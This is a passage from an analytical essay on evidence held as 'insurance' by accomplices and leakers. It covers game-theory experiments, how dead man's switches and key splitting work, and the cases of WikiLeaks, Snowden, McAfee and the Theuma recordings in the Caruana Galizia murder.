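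In meetings between hawks and doves, only the doves could gain a hold over the other player. Once they could penalise a known hawk, their rate of cooperation with hawks rose from 19% to about 50%. Hawks responded by staying out of 55% of these meetings, up from 7% when doves could not punish them. A principal who learns that his accomplice has a tape may also want to break off contact, but by then the crime has happened, and the accomplice would still have the tape.

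### Why people are slow to give others a hold over them

Hiding a label fooled few partners, because they assumed that anyone who did so was a hawk. Gambetta and Przepiorka explain the hawks' reluctance to reveal their labels as instinct. People do not normally advertise their misdeeds, and they need either some knowledge of game theory or hard experience to see that a bad record can be useful.

The hawks may have been more prudent than this suggests. About half of their possible partners were doves, who could punish a hawk but whom he could not punish in return. Some doves might punish him out of resentment at his record, even if he shared the loot. Secrecy was a reasonable way to avoid that risk for a hawk who could not choose his partner. Criminals can often choose their partners, so they may be more willing than the students to exchange secrets. Still, the students' reluctance over a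 €4 risk fits the earlier point that hardly any principal would hand over evidence against himself.

People can be more willing to make themselves vulnerable to a partner when they can do it in small steps. In *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability*, Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017) let players decide how much damage a partner's punishment could do to them. In one version, players chose their level of vulnerability outright. In another, they could raise it gradually, depending on what their partner did. Players learned to cooperate only when they had one of these options. Those who wanted to cooperate made themselves more vulnerable when they could do so gradually, and they cooperated more as a result. Two criminals might similarly share minor secrets before serious ones.

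Older experiments studied "hostages" in the economist's sense of something valuable that a person pledges and will lose if he cheats. *Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) modeled such pledges mathematically and tested the model in several experiments. The results supported the model's prediction that people use hostages when it is in each side's interest to keep its word at every later step. They also supported a role for maximin strategies, in which a player chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome. Such a player might well refuse to hand over a secret even if the exchange would benefit him on average.

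In a later survey, *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) explains that a hostage binds its owner if it is worth more to him than he would gain by cheating, which is €2 in the venture game. The experiments he reviews indicate that hostages increase trust and cooperation much more when the cheated partner receives the forfeited hostage as compensation. Releasing an insurance file ruins the principal but doesn't compensate the dead accomplice. Raub's model also implies that people will pledge a hostage they could lose through bad luck only if it is not too valuable. False alarms pose a similar problem for insurance files.

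### Reporting a partner to the authorities

In the Bologna experiment, one player penalized another directly by imposing a deduction. In *Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2011) made players go through an authority that could also punish the informant. They recruited 256 students in Rome, 32 for each of eight versions of the game, and paired them as rival firms. After each round, a pair had an 85% chance of playing another round.

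Each firm earned 100 points, worth €0.50, under ordinary competition and 180 at the best joint price. A player who secretly undercut that price could make 296 and leave his partner with 20. Talking about prices counted as forming an illegal cartel. In one version, the authority had a 10% chance per round of discovering a cartel and fining both members 200 points. Either member could also report the cartel, but both members then paid the full fine.

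Players tried to form a cartel 59% of the time when they had the option to report it and 31.8% of the time when they did not, even though reporting seems to add to the cartel's risks. Bigoni and colleagues infer that players valued the option as a way to punish a partner who cheated. This supports the idea that evidence can hold a criminal partnership together. However, the comparison involves only two groups of 32 students, each playing among themselves, so some of the gap could come from habits that one group developed.

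Players rarely carried out the threat. When only one partner had undercut the agreed price, the victim reported the cartel in 12 of 61 cases. With a fine of 1,000 points, victims did so in 9 of 101 cases. The cost of reporting probably explains much of this reluctance. Since the authority might have caught the cartel anyway, the net cost of reporting was about 115 points, or less than €0.60, under the 200-point fine. Under the 1,000-point fine with a 2% chance of discovery, it was about 880 points, or €4.40. An accomplice who faces prison has a far stronger reason not to report.

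A threat that people seldom carry out can still affect behaviour. Cartel members charged an average price of 5.72 in the version with the 200-point fine and 4.87 in a version with no fines, authority or reporting. The same group reached a similar conclusion in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2008). Fines without leniency made cartels rarer there but raised their prices, because players used the fines to punish one another.

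### When informing pays

Leniency made players much more likely to use their evidence when they cheated on the cartel. In some versions of the Rome experiment, a player who was the only one to report the cartel paid no fine, while his partner paid in full. He could report in secret just after setting his price, before his partner found out that he had cheated. Players who undercut the agreed price in these versions also reported the cartel in 68 of 104 cases, compared with 1 of 524 without leniency.

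The prospect of betrayal also stopped many cartels from forming. In two versions of the experiment, the fine was 1,000 points and the authority had no chance of finding a cartel by itself, so members could be fined only if one of them reported it. Leniency cut attempts to form a cartel by 25.8 percentage points there. When a lone informant received full immunity, raising the authority's chance of discovery to 2% made no significant difference to attempts, which suggests that players worried mainly about each other.

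These players could respond to their distrust by not forming a cartel. A principal who begins to distrust an accomplice after the crime is already vulnerable to him, and the experiment has no equivalent of silencing the accomplice. The result still supports the view that the chance of the accomplice informing is a large part of the principal's calculation, and it suggests that this chance can change abruptly when prosecutors offer a deal.

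In *Reward self-reporting to deter corruption*, Abbink and Wu (2017) ran bribery games in which they paid players for reporting their own part in a bribe. The reward sharply reduced both bribes and corrupt favours when both the client and the official could report, but had no significant effect when only one of them could. A principal and his accomplice are often closer to the one-sided case, because prosecutors usually want the accomplice's evidence against the principal more than the principal's evidence against the accomplice. People may therefore go on doing illicit business with someone who could profit by turning them in, although a non-significant result does not prove that the reward had no effect.

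The size of the effect also depends on whether the two expect to deal with each other again, but accounts differ on how much. An early version, *Reward Self-Reporting to Deter Corruption* (Wu and Abbink, 2013), describes the reward as only weakly effective between partners who expected to meet again and as a strong deterrent between those who did not. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Three experiments on corruption* (2017), reports that the reward roughly halved the number of bribes in both settings. The 2017 article again finds the strongest effect where players were unsure of meeting again. If that carries over to crime, it supports the earlier argument that an accomplice is more tempted to inform once the job is over.

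Students may also inform more readily than criminals do. *The behavioural foundations of international anti bribery laws* (2026), a bribery experiment in nine countries, found that participants in every country considered it relatively acceptable to report a bribe. An accomplice whose friends and relatives despise informers could lose them by talking, a risk that no student in these games faced.

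### Differences between the games and a real threat

The game in Bologna allowed hawks to run off with the loot, so they broke no rule by doing it. Newer work comes closer to real wrongdoing. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* examines what kind of information helps players work together to cheat the experimenter when each has a reason to double-cross the other. Even in this experiment, the worst a partner can do is take some money.

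Players in these games could not kill their partners, so anyone who held compromising evidence was always there to use it. The games therefore don't show whether a principal believes that a sister, a lawyer or a piece of software will release the evidence after its holder dies.

No one could steal or dispute the evidence either. The computer displayed the hawk's label, his partner knew it was correct, and the penalty followed as soon as the partner asked for it. In the earlier inequality, the release probability therefore depended only on the partner's willingness to act. A real file can be stolen or disputed, and releasing it may not bring a penalty, so the experiments probably overstate how well the same evidence would work outside the laboratory.

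The effect of the low stakes is harder to predict. Students in Bologna earned about €22 on average and those in Rome about €24. A principal who faces life in prison has much more reason than they did to think the threat through and respect it, but also much more reason to hunt for the copies or risk a killing.

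## Encrypted files and automatic release: how they work and how they have performed

The holder of a real insurance file, unlike a player in the laboratory games, needs someone or something to deliver the penalty once he can't. The oldest arrangement is a sealed envelope left with a lawyer, who promises to open it if the holder dies.

With an envelope, a person decides whether to release the evidence. The lawyer holding it can make a few phone calls before he acts, to find out whether the accomplice has been kidnapped or is just on holiday. But he has to hear of the harm first, and a principal who learns his name can rob, bribe or frighten him. The principal may also doubt that the lawyer exists. In *dead man switch*, a pseudonymous post to a cryptography mailing list, StealthMonger (2013) points out that an adversary can inspect an open-source program but can't check whether a lawyer has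 received private instructions.

The program StealthMonger had in mind is a check-in service. In an earlier post, *Snowden "fabricated digital keys" to get access* (2013), he describes a public "robot" that would keep a secret as long as its owner kept sending digitally signed messages, and would release it if the messages stopped. Another participant, James A. Donald, had objected that an adversary could disconnect the robot from the internet. StealthMonger proposed putting it somewhere hard to disconnect, such as a widely used public web server. He admitted that this was not cryptographically strong. The secret would depend on the people who run the server, who could delete it or hand it over.

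The same design works without a computer. One of Schneier's readers wrote that he had used a method learned from studying the KGB, the Soviet security service. The owner gives a package to a partner and mails him a coded message at regular intervals. If a message doesn't arrive, the partner opens the package. The reader thought the method worked only if opponents couldn't reach the partner, and that it worked better for a short time than a long one. Another reader suggested a duress signal, a second code that someone being tortured could send. It would look like a normal check-in to his captors but tell the recipient to release the file.

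A third approach is to spread encrypted copies widely and keep only the passphrase secret, as WikiLeaks did in 2010. An adversary then has to stop the passphrase from getting out, because finding the copies is no longer enough. In Quartz's *How Edward Snowden’s encrypted insurance file might work*, the simplest version has one person hold the file and another hold the key. This version depends on the second person, who could sell the key, lose it or die before the owner does.

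### Splitting the key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir described a way around this. The owner divides the key among, say, five custodians so that any three can rebuild it and any two together learn nothing about it. This works because three points are enough to fix a curve of the form y = a + bx + cx². The owner uses the key as a, picks b and c at random, and gives each custodian one point on the curve.

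Suppose the key is 7 and the curve is y = 7 + 2x + x². The five custodians get the values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three custodians' values rise by 5 and then by 7. On this kind of curve, each increase differs from the last by the same amount, here 2, so the previous increase must have been 3 and the value at x = 0 is 10 − 3 = 7. Two custodians can't work this out, because curves through their two points can have any value at x = 0. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so that two shares don't narrow down the key.

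In *dead man switch*, a reply in the same mailing-list discussion, Gühring (2013) recommends this method for an insurance file. Custodians would each get a share of the key, a full encrypted copy and instructions to follow if they believed the owner was dead or in prison. The instructions could be as simple as starting a computer from a supplied disc and leaving it on for a week. Gühring wanted custodians who were both trustworthy and hard to discover, but few people know five people who meet both requirements.

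### Failing to release and releasing by accident

A switch can release the file by mistake or fail to release it when it should, and most changes that make one failure less likely make the other more likely. Suppose the owner has to check in once a week and has a 0.1% chance of missing each check-in for some innocent reason, such as a lost phone. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.999⁵², or about 5%, in a year and 41% over ten years. Daily check-ins would release the file sooner after a real emergency but raise the yearly risk to 31%.

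False alarms also weaken deterrence. In the base case of the earlier inequality, the holder had a 30% chance of informing, and the file stopped protecting him once that chance reached 60%. Combined with a 41% risk of a misfire over ten years, the 30% becomes a 58% chance that the evidence comes out even if he is left alive. A principal who looks ten years ahead would be close to preferring to kill him.

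Waiting for two missed check-ins in a row reduces false alarms, but one miss makes another more likely, since someone who is in hospital this week may well be there next week. If half of all misses last into the following week, the yearly risk of a false alarm is still about 2.5%, compared with about one in 20,000 if misses were independent. The longer wait also gives the principal up to another week to search for the copies or make the holder talk.

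Another of Schneier's readers proposed a committee that could cancel a release. If any three of five members could do so, and each had an 80% chance of noticing a false alarm and acting, the 5% risk would fall to about 0.3%. However, a principal who found three members could also cancel a genuine release.

Splitting the key has the same trade-off. Requiring more shares to rebuild it makes an early leak less likely but a failed release more likely. The table is calculated for five custodians, assuming each has an 80% chance of acting when the holder comes to harm and a 5% chance of leaking his share early.

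| Shares needed | File comes out when it should | File leaks early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 23% |
| 2 of 5 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.003% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | Almost never |

Requiring three of five shares is more reliable and less prone to leaks than trusting a single custodian, who would act 80% of the time and leak 5% of the time. Requiring all five, an option Quartz mentions, is much less reliable than trusting one person, because losing a single share makes the key unrecoverable.

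These figures assume that the custodians act independently, which is doubtful. They are probably friends or relatives of the same man, and may watch the same news and fear the same people. A 10% chance that the principal finds a list of their names and stops them all would lower the 94% to 85%. A 1% chance of a false report convincing enough to fool them all would raise the risk of an early release from 0.1% to about 1%.

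On 5 August 2016 Edward Snowden tweeted a 64-digit code to his two million followers and later deleted it. According to International Business Times, the Russian news site Sputnik suggested that the code could have come from a dead man's switch, and rumours spread that Snowden had died or been kidnapped. The journalist Glenn Greenwald, who was in touch with him, replied, "He's fine." Custodians without such a contact would have had to decide whether to believe the rumours.

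Even a very reliable switch cannot make the audience believe the evidence. In the earlier three-step example, raising the trigger's reliability from 80% to 94% raises the chance of success from 51% to 60%. If the encrypted copies are also so widespread that one is certain to survive, the chance rises to 75%. Encryption and a better trigger cannot raise it above 80%, because that would require better evidence or a better audience.

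### Time locks and blockchains

Cryptographers have also looked for ways to release a secret without trusting a custodian. In 1996 Ronald Rivest, Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which hide a key behind a very long calculation. Each step depends on the result of the one before, so adding more computers doesn't speed it up. The timing is hard to control. Rivest set a puzzle in 1999 that he expected to last 35 years, and the programmer Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing on an ordinary machine.

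A newer method, available since 2023, controls the release time more precisely. It uses the League of Entropy, a group of organisations that jointly publish random numbers on a fixed schedule. A user encrypts a file so that the number published at a chosen future time will unlock it. Nobody has to do a long calculation, but users have to trust that the network will still be running and that its members won't conspire in large enough numbers to unlock files early.

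Neither method detects whether the holder is alive. A time-locked file comes out on its date whatever the principal does, so the principal gains nothing by sparing the holder. Each month the holder could replace the file with one that has a later release date, but he would have to destroy every old copy, and he cannot do that once he has spread them widely. He could instead leave the locked file with someone who swaps it every month, but then he again needs a trustworthy custodian.

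A blockchain, a shared record synchronized across thousands of computers, can register missed check-ins. This addresses Donald's objection fairly well, because nobody can disconnect all those computers. But anyone can read what is on a public blockchain, so the key has to be stored elsewhere. A practical system would split the key among operators who promise to release their shares when the record shows that the owner has stopped checking in. These operators are still custodians, although they can be strangers to the owner and numerous enough to make bribery expensive.

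Cryptographers have also studied "witness encryption", introduced in 2013, which could in principle let the blockchain record itself unlock the file. For years afterwards, the known general constructions were far too slow for practical use. An accomplice who wants a working switch would probably do better to split the key among a few reliable people. The best-known insurance files have used even simpler methods.

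### WikiLeaks: an unopened file and an accidental release

WikiLeaks posted its insurance file in July 2010, days after it published tens of thousands of military documents on the war in Afghanistan. The leak site Cryptome guessed that a takedown of WikiLeaks or harm to Julian Assange might trigger the release of the decryption key.

Some of this happened. In late 2010 attackers flooded the WikiLeaks website with traffic, and the company that directed visitors to its address dropped it. Mastercard, PayPal and Amazon also withdrew their services. Assange later spent years confined to an embassy in London and then in prison there, and the US government was still seeking his extradition when the High Court ruled in *Julian Paul Assange v Government of the United States of America* (2024). He was freed that June after pleading guilty to one charge. No passphrase for the 2010 file has become public.

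The passphrase may have been meant for release only if Assange died, or the people who held it may have decided not to use it. The file may also have contained little that WikiLeaks did not publish later. Outsiders can't tell, and the US government may not have known either. Uncertainty about the trigger may have discouraged drastic action, but the US still prosecuted Assange.

In 2011 a different encrypted file became readable by accident. It held about 250,000 US diplomatic cables, and Assange had prepared it for David Leigh of *The Guardian*. People often confuse it with the insurance file. Schneier (2011) reports in *Unredacted U.S. Diplomatic WikiLeaks Cables Published* that WikiLeaks said the two files had different keys. One of his readers tried the cables passphrase on the insurance file and got only error messages.

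Christian Grothoff, a computer scientist, gave the fullest account when he testified at Assange's extradition hearing, and the court summarised his evidence in *USA v Assange* (2021). In the summer of 2010 WikiLeaks put the encrypted archive on a website and gave Leigh the passphrase, which was too long for a computer to guess in any reasonable time. According to Stöcker's *Leak at WikiLeaks* (2011), Assange wrote down all but one word of it as an extra precaution and had Leigh memorise the missing word.

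That December, WikiLeaks responded to the attacks by asking supporters to copy its website onto their own servers, and some of these copies included the archive. Grothoff thought people had probably copied it by accident along with thousands of other files. Stöcker traces the spread partly to Daniel Domscheit-Berg, a WikiLeaks spokesman who left after a quarrel with Assange and took a set of data with him. The data included the archive in a hidden folder, apparently without his knowledge. Supporters later shared the data through BitTorrent, a network from which nobody can recall a file.

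On 1 February 2011 Leigh published a book about WikiLeaks that printed the whole passphrase, including the word he had memorised. Anyone who had both the book and the right file could then read every cable. WikiLeaks could not change the passphrase on copies it didn't control, and a public warning would have sent people looking for those copies. Grothoff said WikiLeaks could only distract and delay.

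The secret lasted nearly seven months. Associates of Domscheit-Berg began to talk about the archive because they wanted to show that Assange couldn't be trusted. On 25 August the German weekly *Der Freitag* reported that both the file and the passphrase could be found. It withheld the details, but amateur investigators worked them out within a week. By 1 September Cryptome had published the cables in full, with the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Grothoff concluded from an internal US government report that the defence held that officials had used the passphrase from the book to get their own copy at seven that morning. WikiLeaks published the complete set on 2 September.

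WikiLeaks and *The Guardian* blamed each other. *The Guardian* said that WikiLeaks had described the password as temporary and then had seven months to remove the files. The Associated Press (2011) reported that WikiLeaks accused Leigh of betrayal, while journalists at the newspaper blamed careless security at WikiLeaks. James Ball, one of those journalists, also said that Assange had reused an old password, which Assange "categorically" denied in a note to The Independent's *Uncensored WikiLeaks cables posted online*.

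Whoever was more at fault, nobody broke the encryption. The leak came from human mistakes, not from any harm to Assange. The editor of *Der Freitag* testified that Assange telephoned before its article appeared because he feared for the informants. An accomplice in his place would have lost his protection and enraged the principal at the same time.

The episode also shows a weakness in distributing an encrypted file in advance. Someone who suspects that his sealed envelope has been read can move it, but he can't recall a file from thousands of computers. The passphrase has to stay secret for as long as the contents matter, and anyone who has ever known it could reveal it.

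WikiLeaks nevertheless used the method again. On 31 August, as the cables were leaking, it released a 571-megabyte encrypted file and said that the key would follow "at the appropriate moment", according to *WikiLeaks releases mystery file* (2011). Stöcker could not establish whether the file was the cable archive. Since WikiLeaks planned to release the key anyway, the file looks more like a way to distribute a large publication than a threat.

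### Snowden: several descriptions of one arrangement

Most of what the public knows about Edward Snowden's arrangement comes from Greenwald, one of the first journalists to receive his documents. In June 2013 Greenwald said that many people around the world had encrypted copies they could not read, but that Snowden had arranged for them to get full access "if anything happens at all" to him. In July Greenwald told the Argentine newspaper *La Nación* that the US government should be "on its knees every day" begging for Snowden's safety, according to *Greenwald: Snowden better not be harmed* (2013), a copy of a news report.

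He also called the arrangement "more nuanced" than release on death, and said it was meant to protect against violence by the United States. These statements leave the trigger unclear. "Anything at all" could include an arrest, but a trigger limited to violence would not. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* noted at the time that nobody had said whether arrest or extradition would count. The vagueness may have been deliberate, since an opponent who knows the precise trigger knows exactly how far he can go.

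It is also unclear whether the arrangement was a dead man's switch. Schneier described an automatic system that would send out the key. Greenwald's quoted remarks describe other people gaining access if Snowden came to harm, and mention no check-ins. If so, someone would have to decide that Snowden had been harmed before anything was released, and his silence alone would not be enough. This reduces the risk of a false alarm, but it gives an opponent people to find and pressure. Greenwald was also speaking for Snowden, and his descriptions were part of the threat, so he had a reason to make it sound strong.

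The Fiscal Times' *Snowden May Have Stored 'Doomsday' Info on Data Cloud* (November 2013) reports that seven current and former US officials and other sources told Reuters they believed Snowden had stored a "doomsday" cache on a data cloud. It reportedly included the names of American and allied intelligence staff. Two of the sources said that at least three people held the several passwords needed to open it, and that the passwords worked only during a brief period each day.

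The daily time limit is puzzling because the passphrase of an encrypted file doesn't expire, as *The Guardian* had discovered with the cables. Only a computer that controlled access to the file and refused requests at other hours could impose such a limit. Anyone who copied the file from that computer could ignore the limit, and switching the computer off could block the release. Either the cache depended on a machine that the US government might find, or the sources had misunderstood how it worked. They spoke anonymously and did not know who held the passwords, so the report is better evidence of officials' fears than of how Snowden set up the cache.

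Deterrence, though, depends on the officials' fear. They apparently believed that the cache existed and that its release would do great damage, and one source called it Snowden's "insurance policy" against arrest or physical harm. This is the only one of the three cases with published evidence that people on the threatened side took the file seriously.

The copies held by newspapers were also hard to destroy. *The Guardian* said it destroyed computers containing Snowden's material on GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, after British officials warned it of legal action, but it had already given copies to *The New York Times* and the American news organisation ProPublica. Few hired criminals could find custodians with their own lawyers and offices in another country.

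But each copy also gave foreign intelligence services another target. Schneier (2015), in *The Secrecy of the Snowden Documents*, was certain that Russia and China had not needed to wait for Snowden, since they could get the files by attacking the journalists or the intelligence agencies directly. If he was right, the cache was a weaker threat, because releasing it would reveal less to America's main rivals.

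There is no published evidence that anyone ever triggered the arrangement. An article in Reason said the cache was probably why nobody had "snatched or snuffed" Snowden. But he was also living in Russia, where an American operation against him would have been extremely risky even without the file. The officials who spoke to Reuters said his presence in Moscow was one reason for focusing more on the damage from his leaks than on catching him. Schneier's objection that a third party might kill Snowden to get the documents released has not been tested either.

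### McAfee: a threat with nothing behind it

John McAfee, who created an early commercial antivirus program, feared arrest by the US authorities over unpaid taxes. In June 2019 he tweeted that he had more than 31 terabytes of incriminating data on corrupt governments, and that it would go to the press if he was arrested or disappeared. Thalen reports in *The latest John McAfee conspiracy is that he’s about to topple the Deep State* that in January 2020 McAfee claimed to have both a dead man's switch and "a twice daily check in switch".

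The numbers alone were a reason to doubt McAfee's claim. The Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million files on offshore finance, came to 2.6 terabytes, and McAfee claimed to have nearly twelve times as much. Checking in twice a day would also have been a nuisance, and if he had a 0.1% chance of missing each check-in, he would have had a 52% chance of setting off the release by accident within a year. He had admitted on other occasions to making false claims for publicity.

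Spanish police arrested John McAfee in October 2020 at the request of the United States, and no files appeared. On 23 June 2021, hours after a Spanish court approved his extradition, guards found him dead in his cell near Barcelona. *Rumors surrounding John McAfee's death linked to QAnon conspiracy* (Czopek, 2021) records that his widow told reporters he had not seemed suicidal. The autopsy confirmed suicide, according to *Does a video give proof that John McAfee is alive* (Tereszcuk).

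Many supposed releases followed McAfee's death, but none has been verified. A website titled "Contingency plan activated" counted down from 28 days and linked to a cryptocurrency that McAfee had founded, which rose by more than 700%. The site vanished within two days. People also circulated a tweet in which McAfee appeared to say that he kept the files in a Florida apartment building that had just collapsed. Kertscher (2021), in *Image suggesting John McAfee stored files at collapsed Fla. condo tower is fake*, found no trace of the tweet on his account and no evidence that he had owned an apartment there. *Did John McAfee Put A Dead Man’s Switch On Ethereum?* (2021) described a rumour that the switch was on a blockchain as unlikely.

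The simplest explanation is that McAfee never had the archive. A real archive could have stayed unreleased if, for example, a friend had kept checking in for him or had become too afraid to release it after his death. McAfee's Twitter account remained active while he was in prison, so somebody outside may have been helping him. But a helper who stopped the switch from triggering during his imprisonment would have had little reason to keep doing so once he was dead.

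Forged tweets and a countdown site can appear within days of a celebrity's death. A genuine release would have to compete with such fakes for attention, and the people it implicates could dismiss it as another hoax. The holder can reduce this risk by giving a trusted journalist a way to recognise the real file, such as a digital signature that only the holder could have made.

### Whether the files kept anyone alive

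As far as is known, the US government did not kill any of these three men. It is unclear whether the files protected them, because no study compares leakers who had such files with similar leakers who didn't. Chelsea Manning, the army analyst who gave WikiLeaks the cables, had no known insurance file, and the government imprisoned her but did not kill her.

The survival of all three men is weak evidence that their files protected them. As a rough illustration, suppose the government had a 5% chance of killing each man if he had no file. All three would still have survived 86% of the time, compared with 100% if the files had worked perfectly. Their survival would be stronger evidence if leakers without files had often died, but there is no sign of that.

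The record on arrest and prosecution is clearer, and it is worse for the holders. McAfee threatened to release files if he was arrested, and the United States had him arrested anyway. Assange's file, whatever its trigger was, did not stop the US government from pursuing him for years. Only Snowden avoided custody, and he had Russia's protection.

These cases also differ from an accomplice's. A government can pursue a leaker through the courts, which is much less risky for it than assassination, and it will usually survive a very damaging leak. A businessman who has paid for a murder can't have his middleman extradited, and a single recording might put him in prison for life. He therefore has more reason than a government to respect an insurance file, but also more reason to kill the man who keeps it.

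## The Malta case: a middleman's recordings and a failed prosecution

Melvin Theuma kept the best-documented file of any accomplice in a killing. A car bomb killed the journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia on 16 October 2017. Theuma, a taxi driver, admits arranging the murder and has testified that the businessman Yorgen Fenech commissioned and paid for it. Fenech denies this. On 2 September 2026 a jury acquitted him of complicity in the murder and of criminal association, and the prosecution has appealed. Much of the account of the recordings comes from Theuma, who has admitted under oath that some of his earlier claims were lies.

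### Why Theuma began recording

According to Theuma, Fenech told him outside a restaurant in the spring of 2017 that he wanted Caruana Galizia dead. Theuma approached Alfred Degiorgio, who carried out the murder with his brother George and a third man, Vince Muscat. Police arrested the three that December. Theuma testified that Fenech provided €150,000 in all, €30,000 of it in advance (The Shift News, 2026).

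In April 2018 Vince Muscat approached the police through his lawyer and named Theuma as the man who had requested the killing. According to The Shift News, the lead investigator, Keith Arnaud, later told jurors that much of his information was hearsay, so the police needed other evidence before they could act against Theuma. But word of Vince Muscat's talks with the police leaked, and Theuma began taping Fenech.

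Theuma made the first recording with a phone hidden in his sock. In it, he and Fenech discuss what Vince Muscat might tell the authorities, according to The Malta Independent's *Theuma back on the witness stand as Fenech trial enters day 34* (2026). Theuma told jurors that he feared betrayal and thought only the recordings could protect him. "He's a lion and I'm a mosquito," he said of Fenech. MaltaToday's *Caruana Galizia murder compilation* reports his earlier testimony that he threw away food and wine from Fenech for fear of poison, and pulled out of a trip to France that Fenech had paid for.

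The recordings therefore started about a year after the meeting where, according to Theuma, Fenech ordered the murder. Other accomplices probably also have little reason to record a principal until they become afraid of him, and by then he has already given the order. They can then record only later talk about it, which is often guarded.

On 5 May 2018 the authorities intercepted a call in which Theuma's friend and mentor, Edwin Brincat, appeared to coach him on future recordings. According to The Shift News (2026), Brincat advised him to say "you hired me" instead of "he hired me", to use the other man's name, and to mention Kenneth Camilleri, a former bodyguard of the prime minister. Theuma says Camilleri promised bail for the three men in prison. Brincat told the court that naming Camilleri would give Theuma stronger evidence.

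This advice made sense for an accomplice who needed clear proof, because a man who hears "you hired me" and doesn't object has nearly agreed. It would also have suited someone who wanted to frame Fenech. Arnaud testified that in mid-2018 the police did not know whether the recordings were useful as evidence or whether Theuma was trying to entrap the other man, whom they had not yet identified.

### How Fenech found out

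Theuma says Fenech learned of the recordings on 15 October 2018, when Theuma handed him a box and told him what was on the pen drives, according to The Shift News's report of an early hearing. In 2026 Theuma testified that he had given Fenech recordings, documents about a government job, and a photograph of himself with Keith Schembri, the prime minister's chief of staff. He wanted Fenech to show them to Schembri because he assumed at the time that the two were acting together. He may have meant the delivery as a warning to both.

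Fenech told jurors that he knew about the recording earlier, around the time Vince Muscat started talking to the police, but did not at first understand its purpose, according to MaltaToday's *Yorgen Fenech*. He had heard about it from Johann Cremona, a business partner. One of Theuma's tapes captured the confrontation, in which Fenech told him to turn off his phone and explain himself. Theuma replied that he had recorded Fenech only once, after Camilleri approached him about bail, and would never do it again. Lovin Malta's *A Look At The Exact Moment Yorgen Fenech Found Out* quotes Fenech as responding, "once they get to you, they're going to get to me."

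That remark can sound like a confession, or like the worry of a man who had passed police secrets to Theuma, as Fenech admits he did. Lovin Malta pointed out that Fenech's knowledge of the recordings raises doubts about what he said afterwards, although Theuma insisted that Fenech had believed him when he promised to stop recording. If Fenech learned of the recordings as early as he says, those doubts may extend to most of the tapes.

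Theuma's reply was an odd deterrent, since he played down what he had and offered to stop collecting it. At other times he was more open. Lovin Malta's *Melvin Theuma Pressured To Destroy Crucial Tapes Three Weeks Before Arrest* reports that he told both Fenech and Cremona about the recordings as leverage in case anyone planned to kill him.

### The pressure to destroy the tapes

If Theuma's dates are right, the police knew about the recordings before Fenech did. They had monitored the Degiorgio brothers' calls from prison for months, and by June 2018 they understood that Theuma was secretly taping someone. Arnaud argued against arresting him immediately. Without more evidence, the police would have had to release him after 48 hours, and he would have learned from their questions how much they knew. They also wanted to catch him without losing the recordings. They waited about 17 months to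 arrest him, and in 2019 they opened a money-laundering investigation into his illegal lottery business.

Lawrence Cutajar, then the police commissioner, was also looking for the tapes and asked Brincat whether he knew where they might be. Cutajar maintains that he only wanted to obtain them for the police, according to MaltaToday's *MSS taps have Ġojja coaching Melvin Theuma on Fenech recording*. Theuma confirmed that Brincat, the friend who feared that the police would destroy the tapes, had also asked him to hand them over. Theuma would have found it hard to decide whom to trust with them.

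Three or four weeks before the arrest, Cremona urged Theuma to get rid of the tapes. He said that the money-laundering case was bogus and that the police were really after the recordings. He also asked how Theuma had made them and where he kept them. Theuma recorded this conversation too. Lovin Malta noted at the time that Cremona was not under investigation over the murder or any cover-up.

On 13 November 2019, when Theuma was expecting the police any day, Fenech sent him messages on the encrypted app Signal. One read, "Be 100% sure that you have everything clean," according to Bouvart and Michel, who cited sources close to the investigation. The Shift News (2026) reported Theuma's later testimony that Fenech and Cremona had warned him to clear out anything connected with the murder or his illegal lottery.

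The middleman kept the tapes, but by this time he wanted to use them to seek a pardon. He told the court he had "a better chance than Vince Muscat to get a pardon" because his recordings would incriminate the mastermind.

### The ice cream box and the pardon

Theuma expected to be arrested on 16 November, and testified that either Fenech or Cremona had told him the date. The police noticed him clearing out his garage and realised that he knew about the raid. They arrested him on 14 November as he was parking near his home, and he was clutching an ice cream container.

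The box contained three mobile phones, a voice recorder, three USB sticks, cables, papers, screenshots of chats and the photograph with Schembri. Theuma had also written a note in capital letters that identified him as the middleman and offered proof of "who hired me and paid for the bomb". Arnaud testified that Theuma soon asked to talk about the murder and did not want anyone else to handle the recordings. Officers opened the box later that day in front of the magistrate leading the inquiry, which made it much harder for anyone to lose or destroy the contents.

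He told jurors that he had distrusted the lawyer Fenech lined up for him, a "Dr. Gatt", and had wanted one from the opposition Nationalist Party, according to The Malta Independent. He eventually chose two lawyers who said they would fight for a presidential pardon.

The negotiation took five days. Theuma refused to disclose everything without a pardon, and by 19 November the prime minister, the attorney general and the police commissioner had signed an agreement. He received the pardon once his information had been verified. A letter from Fenech's lawyers, quoted in MaltaToday's *Yorgen Fenech lawyers pen letter to President of the Republic*, dates the pardon to 25 November.

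Less than a day after Prime Minister Joseph Muscat announced that he had promised Theuma a pardon, the armed forces stopped Fenech's yacht as it left Malta early on 20 November, and police arrested him. Schembri resigned within days. Police briefly arrested him and released him without charge. Protesters accused Joseph Muscat of protecting his political allies, and he stepped down in January 2020. Fenech spent more than five years in detention before a court granted him bail in early 2025 (Noll, 2026, *Outrage as Maltese tycoon acquitted in journalist's murder*).

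Informing was hard on Theuma as well. In July 2020, while under police protection and due to testify the next day, he seriously injured himself in what Bouvart and Michel describe as a suicide attempt. He indicated to a magistrate that nobody else was involved. In a note from hospital, he blamed remorse and people doubting his evidence, according to MaltaToday's *‘They’re laughing at me’, Melvin Theuma tells police in written note*. Three psychiatrists later cleared him to continue testifying.

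### The 2026 trial

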